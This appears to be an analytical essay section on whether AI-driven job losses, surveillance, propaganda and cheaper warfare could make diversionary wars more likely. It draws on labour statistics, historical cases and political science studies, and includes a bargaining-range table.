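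## Could AI bring about the conditions for a diversionary war?

AI would have to destroy many jobs or disrupt politics in some other way to bring about a diversionary war. The resulting unrest would have to threaten a leader, who would then have to choose a conflict abroad over safer responses. Burdette and colleagues doubt that what RAND calls "societal destabilization" would lead to war, because leaders facing unrest mostly reform or repress, and AI may bring prosperity.

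The historical record supports the first reason. The second depends on who gets the new wealth, since growth that goes mainly to shareholders won't do much to calm people who have lost their jobs.

Even if AI did cause unrest, it would probably add little to any one country's risk of war. In the earlier example based on Zhang's figures, which are weak evidence, serious unrest raised a state's yearly risk of war from 0.5% to 0.75%. But AI could cause unrest in many countries at once, as the Great Depression did. If 20 states with open territorial disputes each faced an extra 0.25 percentage points of risk, the chance of at least one additional war would be about 5% a year.

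### Has AI destroyed many jobs?

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The job market was weaker than this rate suggests, though the country was far from mass unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and unemployment fell only because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Wages had risen by 3% in a year, less than prices.

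*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with 1.6 million total layoffs in the country in September 2026 alone. The count leaves out jobs that companies quietly stopped filling, but it may include cuts they would have made anyway. Announced cuts blamed on AI reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

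AI has hurt employment most among young people in a few occupations. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman judged in August that the effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, Goldman had seen them spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

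Much larger job losses could still come. Only 25% of American businesses use AI, and its abilities are growing quickly. Goldman expects bigger effects after 2027, particularly in a recession (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Routine jobs such as clerical work also disappeared in steps, during recessions, and did not come back.

One Goldman economist estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers. If they all lost their jobs at once and none found another, American unemployment would rise to about 13%. If the losses came evenly over ten years and each person was out of work for six months, it would rise by less than half a percentage point. The speed of the job losses therefore matters at least as much as their number. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a much faster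 change than in the ten-year scenario.

### Who is getting the money?

Workers' share of American business income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6% in the third quarter, while profits took a record share (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

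AI can't explain most of this decline. The business measure peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), so more than two-thirds of the fall came before modern AI. Barr, an official at the US Federal Reserve, dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

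The prosperity that might prevent unrest has not arrived either. Lichtenberg cites World Bank figures showing global growth of 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly below its average in the 2010s, and Goldman forecasts American growth of 2.4% in 2027. AI might still make countries much richer, but if workers' share of income keeps falling, governments will have to tax and redistribute the gains to keep people content. Rich countries could afford this, but countries that lose jobs to AI and have no AI companies to tax could not. In Oakes's theory, governments that can't afford reform are the most likely to start diversionary wars.

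### Do people rebel against machines?

In 1830 farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken over much of their winter work. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to find where farmers had these machines. They found more riots in those places, and used differences in soil to show that the machines were probably a cause. There was less rioting where labourers could find other work.

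The government hanged 19 of the rioters and transported about 500 to Australia. In 1832 Parliament gave more men the vote, partly out of fear of revolution. Britain did not start a foreign war to distract the labourers. This is only one case, but it supports the link between automation and unrest and counts against the link between unrest and war.

Protests against AI have so far been small and peaceful. On 20 October 2026, activists in 50 American cities and college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development, but only about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union and several large campaign groups among its partners, so the movement could grow. Digital Journal's *Robots protest rampant AI in Poland* (2026) describes a protest in September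 2026 by a group concerned about AI's effect on jobs.

Worry about AI is much more common than protest against it. According to Futurism, seven in ten Americans think AI will make it harder to find work. The article treats serious unrest as a real possibility but calls mass unemployment from AI a major "if". The American protesters blame technology companies and want Congress to regulate them, which gives a president little reason to start a conflict with another country.

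Greece did not start a conflict abroad when its unemployment became severe. After a debt crisis, the unemployment rate rose from about 8% in 2008 to more than 27% in 2013. There were riots and general strikes, and voters abandoned the parties that had governed for decades. Greece also had an old rival in Turkey and unresolved disputes in the Aegean Sea, but its governments cut military spending. Turkey was much stronger, and Greece depended on foreign lenders, so a more powerful and independent country might behave differently.

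### What if AI displaces the elite?

Earlier machines mostly replaced people with little political influence, but AI may replace lawyers, analysts and managers. Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) argues that displacing large numbers of educated people could cause the American state to break down. GZERO Media's *How AI will roil politics even if it creates more jobs* makes a milder argument, describing a possible protest movement like Occupy Wall Street but led by people who work on Wall Street.

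People with money and connections can threaten a government more easily than farm labourers could. The elite unrest that Zhang linked to disputes consisted of purges and government crises, which are struggles among people who hold power. Unemployed lawyers would matter in the same way only if they divided the government or the army. A civil war would also be very different from a diversionary war, though it could spread across borders.

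### A slower route through elections

Even without riots, job losses could lead to conflict if they helped elect nationalist politicians who were more willing to use force. The evidence that job losses help nationalists win votes is better than the evidence for most of the diversion claim. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. People whose likely occupations were more exposed to robots supported the radical right more.

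Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found something similar in the United States. In *Political Machinery* (2018), they estimated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if robot use had not grown in the years before the election. Fewer than 80,000 votes decided the three states, though, so almost anything that helped Trump slightly could have changed the result.

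Voters may also blame foreigners for jobs lost to automation. Nicole Wu found in *Misattributed blame?* (2022) that American workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade and want less immigration. This tendency would make it easier for a leader to blame another country for unemployment. For example, a president could plausibly tell Americans that Chinese AI had taken their jobs, even if American companies had built most of the systems responsible.

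The link between nationalist voting and war is less clear. In *Nationalism and Conflict*, Andrew Bertoli (2017) compared countries that narrowly qualified for the football World Cup with countries that narrowly missed it, and found that the qualifiers became more aggressive towards other states. This suggests that nationalism can cause conflict, but excitement about football differs from anger about jobs. Many nationalist politicians also oppose foreign wars, although Trump campaigned against them and then attacked Iran.

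The most alarming precedent is Germany in the 1930s, where the Depression helped bring to power a leader who already wanted to expand. About six million Germans were out of work in 1932, when the Nazis became the largest party. Gary King and colleagues found in 2008 that the unemployed turned more to the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who were struggling but less likely to lose their jobs. Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939 was not an attempt to distract the unemployed, since Germany had a shortage of workers by then.

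A study that looked for conflict a year or two after unrest would miss this route. But the Depression also led to the New Deal in the United States, and few extreme nationalists have had both Hitler's aims and an army able to pursue them. For AI, each step after the change in voting is still conjecture.

### Cheaper repression

A leader who can prevent protests has less need to distract people from them, and AI-enabled surveillance seems to help prevent them. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that it then reduced unrest. The study used the weather to separate the technology's effect from other changes. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but it had less effect where the police had bought more of the technology.

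Surveillance can also make a government less willing to reform. Xu Xu found in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that Chinese counties with new digital surveillance systems arrested more activists but spent less on public services. So if AI puts people out of work in a dictatorship, its use in surveillance could also reduce the help they get.

Easier repression would not necessarily prevent many wars, because governments often combine repression with conflict abroad, as Russia's did. Surveillance probably does most to prevent gambling for resurrection, in which a leader who expects to lose power risks war to keep it. But the threat to such a leader may come from generals rather than protesters, and nobody has shown that facial recognition prevents coups.

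Armed machines could go further, because they would not refuse to shoot protesters. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December 1989 after the army joined the protesters. A ruler with an automated force might not face that risk, and could keep order at home while soldiers fought abroad. This is conjecture, since no government has yet put down a large revolt with autonomous weapons. RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024) lists AI-enabled repression and manipulation as priority risks, but that is not evidence of how they affect war.

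Democratic leaders gain less from these tools because they can't stay in office by arresting the people who would vote them out. But they can usually retire safely, so they have less reason to risk a war to keep power.

### Making a rally, or spoiling one

AI can write persuasive propaganda. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested articles by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on 8,221 Americans. Of those who read nothing, 24% agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 44% of those who read the AI's articles and 47% of those who read real propaganda. Later models are far more capable and can adapt their arguments to each reader.

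But the experiment measured opinion right after people had read a single article, with no opposing argument. In a democracy, the opposition can use the same tools to argue against a war. Rallies in support of a leader seem to depend partly on opponents staying silent, so AI may make such rallies less likely where critics are free to speak. A dictator who controls the main platforms has a better chance of using AI to rally support, though Russian state television stirred up hostility towards Ukraine before language models were good enough to help.

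AI also makes it easier to fake a pretext for war. In February 2022 American officials accused Russia of planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, which Russia denied. The warning may have spoiled the pretext, but Russia still invaded three weeks later without the video. Fake videos could therefore matter more to leaders who need public support for a war than to those who can fight without it.

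An article on Epsilon Theory, a commentary website, predicts that American leaders will use talk of foreign threats to justify the sacrifices that building AI requires, and that they will need a war or "the functional equivalent thereof". The equivalent is much easier to believe than a war. Politicians already use competition with China to defend AI companies, and blaming China for high electricity prices would be far safer than attacking it. The prediction also differs from the usual diversion claim, because the government would be trying to win support for AI rather than distract people from the damage it had done. Such hostile talk could still make a later crisis harder to settle.

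### A cheaper war needs a smaller motive

The private benefit of war has to exceed the two countries' combined costs of fighting to rule out a settlement. If AI reduces those costs, a smaller private benefit would be enough. The table uses the earlier example, in which state A has a 0.6 chance of victory.

| Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Bargaining range with no private benefit | Private benefit that rules out a settlement |
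|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45–0.75 | more than 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55–0.75 | more than 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55–0.65 | more than 0.10 |

Suppose that A's leader would gain 0.15 from a war. If each side loses 0.15 by fighting, any share for A between 0.60 and 0.75 prevents one. If each side loses only 0.05, A's leader demands at least 0.70 but B will concede no more than 0.65, so no peaceful deal is possible, even though the unrest and the leader's motive are the same. If AI reduces the losses from fighting, it could therefore make diversionary war more likely without increasing leaders' motive for it. Past studies of diversion, which cover wars fought mainly by people, might understate this risk.

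Although the arithmetic is certain, it may not apply to AI. AI has made targeting faster without making the wars in Iran or Ukraine cheap. Using robots or drones may also do little to change voters' support for war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a RAND dissertation, found that robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a proposed military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. This fits the American experiments, in which drones made at most a small difference.

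A war fought mostly by machines might also do less for the leader, since a distant campaign might not be spectacular enough to produce a large rally in public support. If the leader's private benefit fell from 0.15 to 0.05 along with the costs, a settlement would still be possible. Nobody has measured how much such a war would help a leader, so it is unclear whether the benefit would fall more or less than the costs.

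The lower threshold, like the other effects of cheaper war, matters most when a strong state attacks a much weaker one. Such a war would be the easiest to start for domestic reasons, but a quick victory over a weak opponent might do little to impress people who had lost their jobs.
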